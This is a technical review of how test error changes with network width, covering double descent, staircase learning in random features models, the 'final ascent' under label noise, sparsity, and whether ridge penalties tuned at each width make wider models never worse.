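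In one simulation, there were 24,000 training examples (n) and 3,000 input dimensions (d). K₁ can reach full rank at width 8, where the network has 24,008 parameters, and K₂ at width 24,000, where it has 72 million. Test error had a tall peak near width 8 and a small bump near width 24,000, so it fell three times as width grew. Double descent doesn't predict the bump at width 24,000, where the network has 3,000 times as many parameters as examples.

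Adlam and Pennington tested which layer causes the bump by shrinking the last layer's starting weights. Those weights multiply the first layer's gradients, so shrinking them shrinks K₁ toward zero and leaves K₂. As K₁ shrank, the bump grew until it looked like the spike of a random features model at p = n, so the last layer causes the bump. The evidence that the first layer causes the peak at p ≈ n is less direct. The count of independent rows predicts a peak there, and the simulations show one.

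The formula also suggests why the bump is small when both layers train. At widths near n, the kernel is approximately

K ≈ (γ + c s²) · I + (linear similarity of the inputs) + K₂,

where γ is the ridge penalty, s² is the variance of the last layer's starting weights, I is the identity matrix, and c is the variance of the activation's slope. So K₁ adds c s² to the diagonal, exactly as a larger ridge penalty would. In the simulation above, c s² comes to about 0.018, compared with an explicit penalty of 0.000001. Gradients from the first layer act as a regulariser for the last one.

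The error was often lowest at infinite width, but not always. With 24,000 examples, 6,000 inputs, noisy labels and a step-like activation function, it was lowest at an intermediate width between p = n and p = n², well into the overparameterised range. This floor depends on the labels and the activation function as well as the width.

Adlam and Pennington's exact formula covers only widths comparable to n, so the evidence that one curve contains both the peak and the bump comes from simulation. They also trained real networks by gradient descent on 6,000 random inputs of dimension 750, with ReLU units and 20 runs per width, and both features appeared. The networks' results differed from the kernel's predictions at small widths, where training changes the kernel, but the gap closed as width grew.

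There is less evidence from real data. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos trained networks with up to 10,000 units on MNIST, including on sets of 100 and 1,000 images, and reported no bump at h = n. Clean labels and a small bump could explain this, since a slight rise is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot covering many widths. For the full 60,000 images, the bump would be at width 60,000, which is six times the width of their largest network and far beyond where most published sweeps stop.

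### Why error can fall in steps

When n and p are proportional to d, a random features model can learn only the linear part of its target, and any curvature in the target acts as extra noise. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) removed this restriction in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* by letting n and p grow as any powers of d.

Any reasonable target on the sphere splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The number of independent patterns of degree k is roughly d^k/k!. With d = 100, there are 100 linear patterns, 5,049 quadratic ones and 171,600 cubic ones. To learn a part, the model needs many more examples than that part has patterns, and also many more features. If n = d^a and p = d^b, the model learns every degree up to the whole-number part of the smaller exponent, and almost nothing above it. Hu and colleagues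 condense this into a rule of thumb:

R(n, p) ≈ max{ R(n, ∞), R(∞, p) },

where R is the excess test error. The first term is the error with these n examples and unlimited width, and the second is the error with these p features and unlimited data.

Take d = 100 and n = 100,000, which is d^2.5, so there is enough data for the linear and quadratic parts but not for the cubic part. Suppose the target has a total variance of 1, of which the linear part contributes 0.5, the quadratic part 0.2 and the cubic part 0.3, and the labels have no noise. Treating each step as complete gives this idealised sweep:

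| Features p | Parts learned | Error, suitable ridge penalty | Error, penalty near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | Linear | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | Linear, quadratic | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | Linear, quadratic | 0.30 | Unbounded |
| 1,000,000 | Linear, quadratic | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10,000,000 | Linear, quadratic | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Error drops as p passes about 100 and again between 5,000 and 10,000. After that, more width does not help, because the cubic part has more patterns than there are examples. In the last column, the peak at p = n is in the middle of the plateau. Near that peak, the formula of Hu and colleagues multiplies the unlearned part by 1 + p/(n − p) when p < n and by 1 + n/(p − n) when p > n.

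At d = 100 the steps are not sharp. When data are plentiful, the share of the quadratic part that the model has not yet learned is

½ [1 − ψ − q + √((1 + ψ + q)² − 4ψ)],

where ψ is p divided by the number of quadratic patterns, and q compares the activation's variance above degree two with its variance at degree two. With q = 0.1, the unlearned share is 91% at about 500 features, 27% at 5,000 and 1% at 50,000. One step therefore takes up about a hundredfold range of widths, while the linear and quadratic steps are only fiftyfold apart. A real curve would look like a slope with a bend in it, and clear flat steps need a much larger d. Simulations by Hu and colleagues, with d = 50 or 100 and 100 runs per setting, matched their formulas closely.

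The staircase can also produce a floor. Suppose there are only about 5,000 examples of the same target, as many as there are quadratic patterns. A very wide model then has barely enough data to learn the quadratic part, which is the square-table problem again, and the cubic part, which it cannot learn, acts as label noise. With q = 0.1 and almost no ridge penalty, the formula gives an error of 0.67 at infinite width. A much narrower model, with enough features for the linear part but too few for the quadratic part, has an error of 0.50 in the limit of large d. The best width is therefore finite and smaller than the number of examples. Hu and colleagues describe such cases as under-regularised.

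### Which limit is a plateau showing?

In this model, a width sweep can be flat because the network is not yet wide enough for the next step or because it has too few training examples. A single sweep can't distinguish these causes, but repeating it with more data often can. In the example, increasing n from 100,000 to 10 million leaves the error at 0.50 when p = 1,000, because the model has too few features for the quadratic part. When p = 1,000,000, the same increase brings the error from 0.30 most of the way to zero, because the model already had enough features for the cubic part and lacked only examples.

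The stretch around p = 20,000 is harder to diagnose. Neither extra width nor extra data helps on its own, because 20,000 features and 100,000 examples are both too few for the cubic part. An experimenter who tested each change separately might conclude that the error had reached its limit. Reducing it takes both changes together, so the second sweep has to include the wide networks too.

The increase in data also has to be large. At d = 100, there are 34 times as many cubic patterns as quadratic ones, so doubling n will usually leave the model on the same step. If test error stays flat after doubling, that is weak evidence that width is the limit.

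Some plateaus remain however large n and p become, because the features lack a component needed to fit the target. Hu and colleagues assume that the activation function has a component of every degree up to the one being learned. ReLU units without an added constant have no cubic component, or any of higher odd degree, so a random features model built from them never learns a cubic target. Adding a nonzero constant inside the ReLU avoids the problem.

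### Peaks and steps in trained networks

Recent theoretical work still shows the familiar peak in test error at the interpolation threshold. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) plots test error against width for networks with quadratic units, 400 inputs and noisy labels. As regularisation weakens, a pronounced peak appears near the width where training error levels off. Error falls again at larger widths, and the sweep shows no further peak.

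The staircase has much less support outside the model that predicts it. The simulations that confirm it use random features, inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and targets that are simple polynomials along a single direction. Real images vary a great deal along some directions and little along others, so the steps for different directions would probably start at different widths and blur into a smooth decline. That would fit the steady power laws Bahri and colleagues measured. A network that changes its hidden layers can also find the few directions that matter and learn a quadratic or cubic function of them with fewer units than there are patterns, so the counts of 5,049 and 171,600 don't predict where its plateaus should end.

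*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that even the ordinary peak of double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of large language models or vision transformers (image models with the same design). It suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may explain the absence. These practices also suppress the nonlinear peak in the random features model, because that peak takes long training to form. There is no reason to expect them to remove flat steps, because a shortage of features or data remains however long training lasts.

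## When does label noise make the widest networks worse?

In the staircase model of Hu and colleagues, the part of the target that the network could not learn acted as label noise and could make a finite width the best one. Wrong labels can do the same. They can sharpen the peak near the interpolation threshold and also make test loss rise again at the largest widths, after the second descent. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, called this late rise the final ascent. They derived it in a solvable model and then looked for it in trained networks.

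### A noise term that grows with width

Each training example in the model has d random inputs. The true answer is a weighted sum of these inputs with a variance of about 1, and the label is the true answer plus noise of variance σ². The network has p hidden units with no activation function. Its first-layer weights stay at their random starting values, which have variance 1/d, and ridge regression fits the second layer. Test loss is the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true answer, so a network that always outputs zero has a test loss of about 1.

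Here γ = p/d is the width divided by the input dimension, whereas in the linear regression model γ was the number of features per training example. The noise variance divided by the number of examples per input dimension is κ = σ²/(n/d), which Xue and colleagues call the noise-to-sample-size ratio. With 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 25, κ is 0.25. The formulas hold in a limit where n, d, p and n/d all go to infinity while γ and κ stay fixed. The ridge penalty λ enters them as λ₀ = λd/n.

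Test loss then splits into squared bias, clean variance and noise variance. Clean variance is the scatter that random inputs and random first-layer weights would cause even with perfect labels. Noise variance is the extra scatter from the label noise. Bias falls with width, and clean variance rises and then falls, a pattern that *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported for deep networks. Xue and colleagues added the noise variance, which rises with width:

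V = (κ/2) · [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1) / √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)].

Take λ₀ = 0.5. At γ = 1 the square bracket is 3 − 3.5/1.5 = 0.67, so V is 0.33κ. At γ = 4 it is 6 − 17/3.77 = 1.50, so V is 0.75κ. As γ goes to infinity, V tends to κ. For κ = 0.25, the model gives these values:

| Width over inputs, γ | Squared bias | Clean variance | Noise variance | Test loss |
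|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.814 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.136 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.187 | 0.210 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.235 |
| Infinity | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss has a floor near γ = 4 and then climbs by about a fifth.

To see where the rise comes from, consider one direction in the space of inputs. The random first layer passes a signal along that direction with some strength x, and ridge regression recovers the share x/(x + λ₀) of it. It also fits the same share of the label noise along that direction. If u is the share it misses, the direction's contribution to the loss is

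u² + κ(1 − u)².

The strength x averages γ, because every input feeds p weights of variance 1/d. A wider network therefore has a larger x and a smaller u. As the width goes to infinity, the network fits all of the signal and all of the noise, and its loss approaches κ. The lowest possible loss is κ/(1 + κ), which the network would reach by missing a little of both, with u = κ/(1 + κ).

So the floor lies at most κ²/(1 + κ) below the infinite-width loss. This bound is half of the infinite-width loss when κ = 1, a fifth when κ = 0.25 and 1% when κ = 0.01. Xue and colleagues describe the final ascent as appearing once κ is large enough. In their formulas, the loss approaches its limit from below for any positive noise and penalty, but at small κ the rise is too slight to see on a plot.

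### Why a stronger penalty makes the rise easier to see

One might expect regularisation to cure the problem, since its purpose is to stop a model from fitting noise. Xue and colleagues found that a stronger penalty makes the final ascent more visible. As λ₀ goes to zero, the noise variance becomes κ times the smaller of γ and 1, so it stops rising at γ = 1. The same three terms at κ = 0.25 give these test losses:

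| γ | No penalty | λ₀ = 0.05 | λ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.612 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.210 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Infinity | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a penalty, the loss levels off as width grows. The penalty lowers the loss at intermediate widths but doesn't change the limit, so the loss now rises towards that limit at larger widths. The penalty didn't make any of the wide networks worse. Xue and colleagues use the word "exacerbates", which accurately describes the change in the curve's shape but could mislead someone deciding whether to regularise.

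The rise depends on holding λ fixed while the first layer's total output grows with width. At γ = 16, a penalty of 0.5 is tiny compared with a signal strength of about 16, so the network behaves almost as if it had no penalty. Re-tuning the penalty at each width might therefore remove the rise.

In this limit, n/d goes to infinity while p/d stays finite, so the network always has far fewer units than examples and never fits its noisy labels exactly. The theorem therefore describes a late rise in a network that is not overparameterised. To cover other cases, Xue and colleagues simulated the model with 100 inputs and between 20 and 400 examples. With a penalty λ of 0.2, they saw a final ascent at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples.

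Whether it can occur depends on whether the noise variance is still rising at large widths. Xue and colleagues tabulated its shape, and its size at width 10,000 in units of σ²:

| Training examples (100 inputs) | Shape, λ = 0.01 | Size | Shape, λ = 0.2 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rises, then falls | 0.26 | Rises, then falls | 0.25 |
| 50 | Rises, then falls | 1.0 | Rises | 1.0 |
| 100 | Rises | 50.2 | Rises | 10.5 |
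| 200 | Rises | 1.0 | Rises | 1.0 |
| 400 | Rises | 0.33 | Rises | 0.33 |

Except in the row for 100 examples, the sizes match those for ordinary linear regression on the 100 inputs. With n examples, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives 100/(n − 100) when n is above 100 and n/(100 − n) when n is below 100. A very wide network without activation functions is that regression with almost no penalty left. The huge values at 100 examples are the linear peak that d'Ascoli and colleagues found where the number of examples equals the number of inputs.

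Going from 20 examples to 100 creates the final ascent, because the noise variance no longer falls at large widths. Going from 100 to 400 has the opposite effect, shrinking the ascent about 30-fold at the stronger penalty without changing its shape. Xue and colleagues have no complete theory of this pattern.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

Xue and colleagues then trained real networks and tested them on clean labels. They used two-layer ReLU networks for MNIST and ResNet34, a 34-layer relative of ResNet18, for CIFAR-10, widening the ResNet in the same way as Nakkiran and colleagues. To measure bias and variance separately, they split the MNIST training set into 20 parts and the CIFAR-10 set into 5, and trained one network per part with a squared-error loss. Each network had only 3,000 digits or 10,000 photographs to learn from. At first the variance rose and then fell as the networks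 widened. When they raised the share of random labels, it climbed again at large widths, as in the solvable model, and the test loss also rose there.

Weight decay, the ridge penalty applied to all of a network's weights, had the predicted effect. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, doubling it from 0.0005 to 0.001 changed the curve from ordinary double descent to one with a final ascent.

The type of label noise also affects whether the widest networks get worse. Symmetric noise gives an image a random label, while asymmetric noise confuses similar classes, so that trucks become cars, deer become horses, and cats and dogs are swapped. Asymmetric noise is closer to how people mislabel things. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a cross-entropy loss (which penalises a low probability on the right class) and the common weight decay of 0.0005, 30% asymmetric noise was enough for a final ascent.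 At 40% noise, the ascent appeared with asymmetric noise but not with symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 the difference was not obvious, possibly because the swaps there, between neighbouring classes within a group, were less lopsided.

More examples weakened or removed the late rise, as κ predicts. With 60% random labels and a weight decay of 0.001, the rise appeared when the networks trained on one-twentieth of MNIST but not when they trained on half. On CIFAR-10, it appeared with one-twentieth of the data but not with one-fifth. Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 also had a final ascent, which more data weakened. The easiest remedy for label noise may be to add more examples, even if their labels are just as noisy.

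### Loss can rise while accuracy holds

The thresholds of 20% and 30% noise apply to test loss, and test error need not rise when test loss does. Suppose 40% of labels in a ten-class problem are replaced by a random class, which is sometimes the right one. A well-trained network then gives the right class an output of about 0.64 and each of the others 0.04. Its squared loss against the clean label is 0.36² + 9 × 0.04² = 0.144. If noise variance adds independent scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every output, the loss rises by 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, or about 70%. But the right class leads by 0.6, which is more than four standard deviations of the difference between two outputs, so only about one answer in 10,000 changes.

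Scatter in the outputs causes more errors when label noise is asymmetric. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", the outputs for a cat are about 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and the same scatter flips about 8% of the answers. A rise in loss is therefore much more likely to reduce accuracy when the mislabelling follows a pattern. This arithmetic assumes independent scatter, which real networks may not have, but it is a good reason to plot both loss and accuracy before choosing a narrower network.

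### Training methods that resist wrong labels

Xue and colleagues tested two training methods designed for noisy labels. Networks tend to fit correct labels first, so early-learning regularisation (ELR) keeps each prediction close to its running average from earlier in training. DivideMix discards the labels that are probably wrong and uses those images as unlabelled data. The final ascent appeared with both methods.

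ELR seemed to strengthen the final ascent. Without ELR, there was no final ascent on one-fifth of CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise. With ELR, there was one on the full dataset with only 40% noise, where κ should be much smaller. Xue and colleagues see such methods as strong regularisers, which would make them act like a large penalty in the solvable model. However, the comparison is confounded because the ELR networks trained for 120 epochs with an initial step size of 0.02, and the others for 500 epochs with 0.1.

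A different noise-resistant method gave the opposite result. *Self-Adaptive Training* tested its method on images with randomly corrupted labels and reports that it turns double descent into a single descent, with error falling as capacity grows. So resistance to noise does not by itself produce a late rise. The comparison is again loose, because that curve shows error and the final ascent is a rise in loss.

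Xue and colleagues also tested Belkin's smoothness explanation of the second descent under label noise by training small convolutional networks to tell dogs from aeroplanes. For each network, they multiplied together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, which gives an upper bound on how abruptly the output can change. As width grew, this product fell with clean labels but rose with 40% label noise. An upper bound can be far from the true value, so the experiment only suggests that noise reverses the link between width and smoothness.

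### Wide networks with few weights

A second way to shrink a network is to delete weights at random before training and keep them at zero. In a three-layer version of the linear model, Xue and colleagues proved that keeping a fraction α of the weights, called the density, has exactly the same effect as dividing the penalty λ₀ by α. At 10% density, a penalty of 0.05 therefore acts like a penalty of 0.5. When κ = 0.25, this lowers the best loss from 0.23 to 0.21 and increases the width that achieves it from fewer than 2 units per input to about 4.

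Trained networks showed the same effect. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, loss fell as density rose, but with 40% noise it was lowest at an intermediate density. An intermediate density was also best on a set of car photographs from the web, with real labelling errors in roughly 30% or 70% of the images. In a ResNet34 of width 16 trained with 50% noise, varying density reached a lower loss than varying weight decay did, so deleting weights does more than regularise. Sparsity also helped accuracy, as the sparsest networks were the most accurate in sweeps over both width and density on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

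Without label noise, widening a network while keeping the number of weights constant usually helps. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) reports significant gains on image classification from widening randomly thinned networks, until they become too sparse to fit the training data. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, widening at a constant number of weights lowers the loss steadily at κ = 0, but at κ = 0.64 the loss either follows a U-shape or rises steadily.

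Moderate thinning can also reduce test accuracy. In *Sparse Double Descent* (2022), accuracy under label noise typically fell as more weights were removed, then rose, then collapsed. Even random removal could produce this pattern, which resembles double descent traced from larger to smaller models. An experimenter who stopped at moderate sparsity would see only the initial drop.

### Do other sweeps show the late rise?

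The closest replication, *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (Rahimi, Refael and colleagues, 2024), uses a different task, in which networks learn to reproduce their own input after passing it through a narrow layer. This task has no labels, so the noise was in the inputs. The paper reports a final ascent in several cases, using 5 to 15 seeds per setting. On artificial data with noise in 40% of the input features, test loss rose once the hidden layers had more than 300 units. The rise also appeared when the training and test data came from different distributions, and on a nonlinear artificial dataset it grew steeper as the noise got stronger.

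Other results from the same experiments fit the noise account less well. On measurements of gene activity in single cells, the final ascent appeared with little or no added noise (0% to 20% of samples), which may be because real cell measurements are already noisy. With noise in 10% of the features, loss on those data was still falling past 2,600 hidden units. Rahimi and colleagues suspect a connection with the final ascent in supervised learning but have not analysed it.

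In width sweeps on image data with moderate label noise, test error mostly does not rise again at the largest widths. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports ordinary double descent with 10% and 20% noise, for two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images and for five-layer convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues also saw no late rise in a ResNet-18 sweep with up to 20% noise, and their stated training recipe includes no weight decay. These results do not contradict Xue and colleagues, who needed a weight decay of 0.001 and a fifth of the data to see the rise at 20% symmetric noise.

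Results with heavy label noise are a more direct challenge. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, the task Kam and colleagues used, with the prime 113. The networks had widths from 17 to 4,097 and trained for 200,000 epochs, with up to 80% of the training examples mislabelled. Once the networks were wide enough to fit every label, more width never lowered test accuracy, and wider networks generally had lower test loss. This held for three optimisers and several strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay moved the start of the second descent to larger widths, whereas the solvable model would have predicted a clearer rise in test error at the largest widths.

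One possible reason for the difference is that the networks in Liu and Lu's second descent had already fitted all the noise, so extra width could not make them fit more of it. In the model of Xue and colleagues, extra width hurts because it lets the network fit noise that a penalty had kept it from fitting. Another possible reason is that modular arithmetic has an exact rule to learn, while photographs do not. Liu and Lu trained networks with 80% wrong answers, then kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. The resulting networks were almost perfect on test data, so the original networks had learned the rule as well as memorising the noise.

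In some of Liu and Lu's sweeps, accuracy did not rise steadily with width. With quadratic and GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU), it levelled off but did not decline. Networks that had to use the same weights for both input numbers could not memorise random answers that depended on the order of the numbers, and their accuracy did not change steadily with width. For these networks, Liu and Lu suggest that choosing the weight decay well may matter more than adding units. Their default runs used a single seed, so a small dip in any one curve is weak evidence that extra width reduces accuracy.

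Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the noise variance itself. Arpit starts from a network that fits clean labels, adds a little noise to those labels, and calculates how far the network's predictions move when it adjusts to them. The movement is approximately

σ² · Σᵢ Bᵢᵢ/sᵢ²,

where each sᵢ measures how strongly one combination of weight changes affects the outputs on the training examples, and Bᵢᵢ measures how strongly it affects them on test inputs. Directions with a tiny sᵢ do the damage, because fitting the noise there takes large changes in the weights. In very wide networks no sᵢ is close to zero, so the sum is small. In experiments with 1,000 examples and 20 inputs, and with networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the movement shrank as width grew.

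Both results can be true because they describe different experiments. Arpit's network has already learned the right answers before the noise is introduced, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1, which is small enough for a linear approximation to hold. Xue's networks are trained on wrong labels from the first step, with enough of them to change what the networks learn. Arpit notes that large noise breaks the approximation and that the exact solution the formula assumes is out of reach for modern deep networks. The formula is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning a good model on slightly noisy data than to training a model from scratch when a third of the labels are wrong.

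Which case applies may depend on the size of the network relative to the data. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen et al. observed that fitting the training set did a ResNet little harm on CIFAR-10 but more on ImageNet, which has many more images. They proved that fitting noisy labels can do substantial harm when the parameters do not greatly outnumber the examples, and that very large models avoid this harm. If so, a network that looks too wide on a large, noisy dataset may be too narrow, and checking this would require a sweep to much greater widths.

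## Does more width always help if regularisation is tuned at every width?

In the solvable model with a final ascent, the ridge penalty stayed fixed as the network widened, and the size of the ascent depended on that choice. An experimenter could instead tune the penalty at each width and plot the lowest error. For models that train only the last layer, several results indicate that this tuned curve never rises.

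To state the claim exactly, let R(n, p, λ) be the expected test error with n training examples, p features and ridge penalty λ, averaged over training sets and over any random features. Then for every p′ > p,

min over λ of R(n, p′, λ) ≤ min over λ of R(n, p, λ).

The inequality compares two minima, usually at different values of λ. It allows plateaus and does not restrict the shape of the curve at any single λ. It also assumes that the experimenter finds the best λ exactly.

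The claim isn't trivial, because ridge regression can't selectively ignore a larger model's extra features. Its penalty has the same strength for all the weights.

### Proofs for linear regression

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved the claim for linear regression on independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. Their first proof was for the number of examples rather than the number of features, and it shows the mechanism most clearly.

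Let the model have d features, let the noise variance be σ², and let B be the sum of the squared true weights. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/B, whatever the number of examples. With 500 features, σ = 0.5 and B = 1, it is 125. At this penalty the expected test error is

σ² + E[ Σᵢ σ² / (sᵢ² + dσ²/B) ],

where the sum runs over d directions and sᵢ² measures how much the training inputs vary along direction i. A direction that no example covers has sᵢ² = 0 and contributes B/d, or 0.002 here, which is all of its signal. If sᵢ² is 125, the contribution halves to 0.001. Adding an example adds a row to the table of inputs, and a standard result about such tables shows that no sᵢ can shrink. Every term therefore falls or stays the same.

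The proof works for any finite number of examples and features and for any true weights. It also covers penalties stronger than the best one.

To study model size, Nakkiran and colleagues gave the model only p random combinations of the D numbers in each input. The part of the signal that these combinations don't capture acts as extra noise, and it shrinks as p grows. They proved that test error never rises with p when regularisation is tuned at each p.

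One case has 100 examples, 400 input numbers, a total signal of 4 and a noise variance of 1. For large problems in these proportions, the excess error of a model with p features at the best penalty is 1 + √(9 − p/100). It falls from 3.83 at 100 features to 3.65 at 200, 3.45 at 300 and 3.24 at 400. Without a penalty, the excess errors at these four widths are infinity, 6.00, 4.00 and 3.33.

The best penalty also changes along the way, from about 400 at 100 features to 100 at 400, because less of the signal remains hidden. (The paper's lemma calls the best penalty constant across model sizes, but its own formula depends on the size.)

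### Why random features get better

Hidden units are not independent inputs of equal variance. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to random features models with any target function. The extension assumes that each feature's weight vector is drawn independently from the same distribution.

In the limit of infinitely many features, the model is a kernel method, and the kernel splits the target into separate patterns. Pattern i has a strength aᵢ, which sets how easily the model learns it, and carries an amount vᵢ² of the signal. A finite model learns the share

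Lᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + t)

of pattern i, where the threshold t depends on the examples, the features and the penalty. The shares add up to at most n or p, whichever is smaller. Write z for the sum of the shares and q for the sum of their squares. Rearranged, the formula of Simon and colleagues for the test error is

error ≈ [Σᵢ vᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)(1 − Lᵢ(p − z)/(p − q)) + σ²] / [1 − (q + (z − q)²/(p − q))/n].

If we add features and strengthen the penalty just enough to keep t the same, the shares, z and q don't change either. Since no share exceeds 1, z is at least as large as q, so the ratio (p − z)/(p − q) rises towards 1 and the numerator of the error formula falls. The term (z − q)²/(p − q) shrinks, so the denominator rises. The larger model therefore has a lower error than the smaller one even before we find its own best penalty.

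For example, with n = 200, z = 50 and q = 40, a half-learned pattern adds 0.292 of its signal to the numerator at 100 features, 0.253 at 1,000 and 0.250 with infinitely many features. Dividing by the denominator multiplies the whole numerator by 1.263, 1.251 and 1.250 at those three widths.

A finite set of random features gives a noisy version of the kernel, and adding features reduces the noise. Similarly, the variance from initialisation shrinks as networks get wider, with the infinitely wide model as the ideal. The regularisation penalty separately controls how closely the model fits its data, and tuning it prevents the larger model from overfitting.

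The result is a rigorous theorem about an approximate formula. Simon and colleagues derived the formula by treating the patterns as independent Gaussian variables, and they describe the derivation as nonrigorous. They checked it by fitting random features models to 256 examples, using artificial data and CIFAR-10 photographs. The measured errors agreed closely with the formula.

Hu and colleagues fully prove their formula, but only for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and in the limit of many dimensions. They observe in their curves that the error falls steadily with p at fixed n when they choose the best penalty at each point, but they don't state this as a separate theorem. A guarantee of steady improvement may be of little practical use, because the tuned curve is nearly flat once features greatly outnumber examples.

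### When the best penalty is close to zero

Many sweeps use little or no regularisation and still show falling error. One explanation is that almost no penalty can be the right amount. For infinitely many features, Simon and colleagues studied tasks in which the strength of pattern i falls as i^(−α) and its share of the signal as i^(−β). With plenty of data, the best penalty is effectively zero exactly when

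relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

Relative noise means the noise variance divided by the error that the unpenalised model would make on noise-free labels. With α = 1.5 and β = 2, the limit is 0.67. An exact fit to the training set can therefore reduce test error even when label noise is substantial, provided that the signal is mainly in patterns that the kernel learns early.

Simon and colleagues tested this with a convolutional kernel on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The best penalty was close to zero on all three but became clearly positive when they added label noise. An unpenalised sweep may therefore already be close to a tuned one at large widths when the labels are clean, but probably not when many are wrong.

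### The late rise under label noise

Xue and colleagues derived the final ascent in a random features model with a fixed penalty, so it does not directly contradict the claim about tuned regularisation. Their formulas also allow a calculation with the best penalty at each width.

With width γ, penalty λ₀ and noise κ scaled as before, the test loss is the average of u² + κ(1 − u)² over directions, where u is the share of the signal that the network misses. Setting F = √(γ² + 2(λ₀ − 1)γ + (λ₀ + 1)²), the two averages needed are

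E[u] = (F − λ₀ − γ + 1)/2,

E[u²] = (λ₀(γ + 1) + (γ − 1)²)/(2F) + (1 − γ)/2.

For γ = 8 and λ₀ = 7.5, F is 15.5, E[u] is 0.5 and E[u²] is 0.258. With κ = 1 the loss is then 0.258 + (1 − 1 + 0.258) = 0.516. Repeating this for other penalties and widths, still with κ = 1, gives:

| Width over inputs, γ | Loss at λ₀ = 0.5 | Best λ₀ | Loss at best λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.83 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 1.6 | 0.571 |
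| 4 | 0.772 | 3.55 | 0.533 |
| 8 | 0.878 | 7.5 | 0.516 |
| Infinity | 1.000 | Grows with γ | 0.500 |

When the penalty is tuned at each width, the loss keeps falling as the network gets wider, whereas at the fixed penalty it reaches a minimum near γ = 2 and then rises by 50%. With less noise (κ = 0.25), the tuned loss also keeps falling, from 0.209 at γ = 4 to 0.200 at infinite width.

The best λ₀ grows roughly as κγ, along with the signal that the random layer passes on as it widens. The final ascent in this model happens because wide networks are under-regularised.

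Whether a penalty counts as "fixed" depends partly on convention. Simon and colleagues multiply their penalty by the number of features, and Hu and colleagues divide the network's output by √p, which has the same effect, so in both cases a constant setting means a penalty that grows with width. If λ₀ starts at 0.5 for γ = 2 in the table's model and grows in proportion to width, the loss goes from 0.651 to 0.658 at γ = 4, 0.668 at γ = 8 and 0.680 at infinity. A slight floor remains because the starting penalty was too weak, but most of the rise disappears. Two experimenters who both report a constant penalty could therefore see quite different curves.

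Xue and colleagues changed the weight decay between sweeps but kept it constant across widths within each sweep, so their results for trained networks don't show whether tuning it at every width would remove the rise in practice.

### A floor that survives tuning

Hastie and colleagues reported a case in linear regression where test error seems to be lowest at about one feature per training example, even with the best penalty. In their model, the label depends on many features and the regression uses only some of them.

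Let r be the number of visible features per example, S the visible signal, H the hidden signal and N = 1 + H the noise including the hidden part. At the best penalty, the excess error for large problems is

H + (S/2r) · [√(c² + 4rλ) − c], with λ = rN/S and c = 1 − r + λ,

where λ is the penalty divided by the number of examples. The total signal is 4 in both columns of the table below. In the middle column, every feature carries an equal share of it, as in the random combinations that Nakkiran's group studied, and there are four features per example in total. In the right-hand column, the hidden share is 1/(1 + r), so early features carry much more than late ones.

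| Features per example, r | Tuned error, equal shares | Tuned error, most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| 1.4 | 3.76 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 3.65 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| 10 | – | 3.74 |
| Infinity | – | 4.00 |

The error in the right-hand column has a floor near r = 1.4 that no single penalty removes. At r = 3, both models have access to three-quarters of the signal and have the same error. The fourth feature per example adds the last quarter of the signal in one model but only another 5% in the other.

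As in regression without a penalty, the difference comes from the order of the features. The theorems assume that features are drawn at random, so a late feature is on average as useful as an early one. In the right-hand column, the useful features come first. A penalty weak enough to let the model exploit them also lets it fit noise with the late ones, while a penalty strong enough to suppress the late ones also shrinks the weights on the useful ones.

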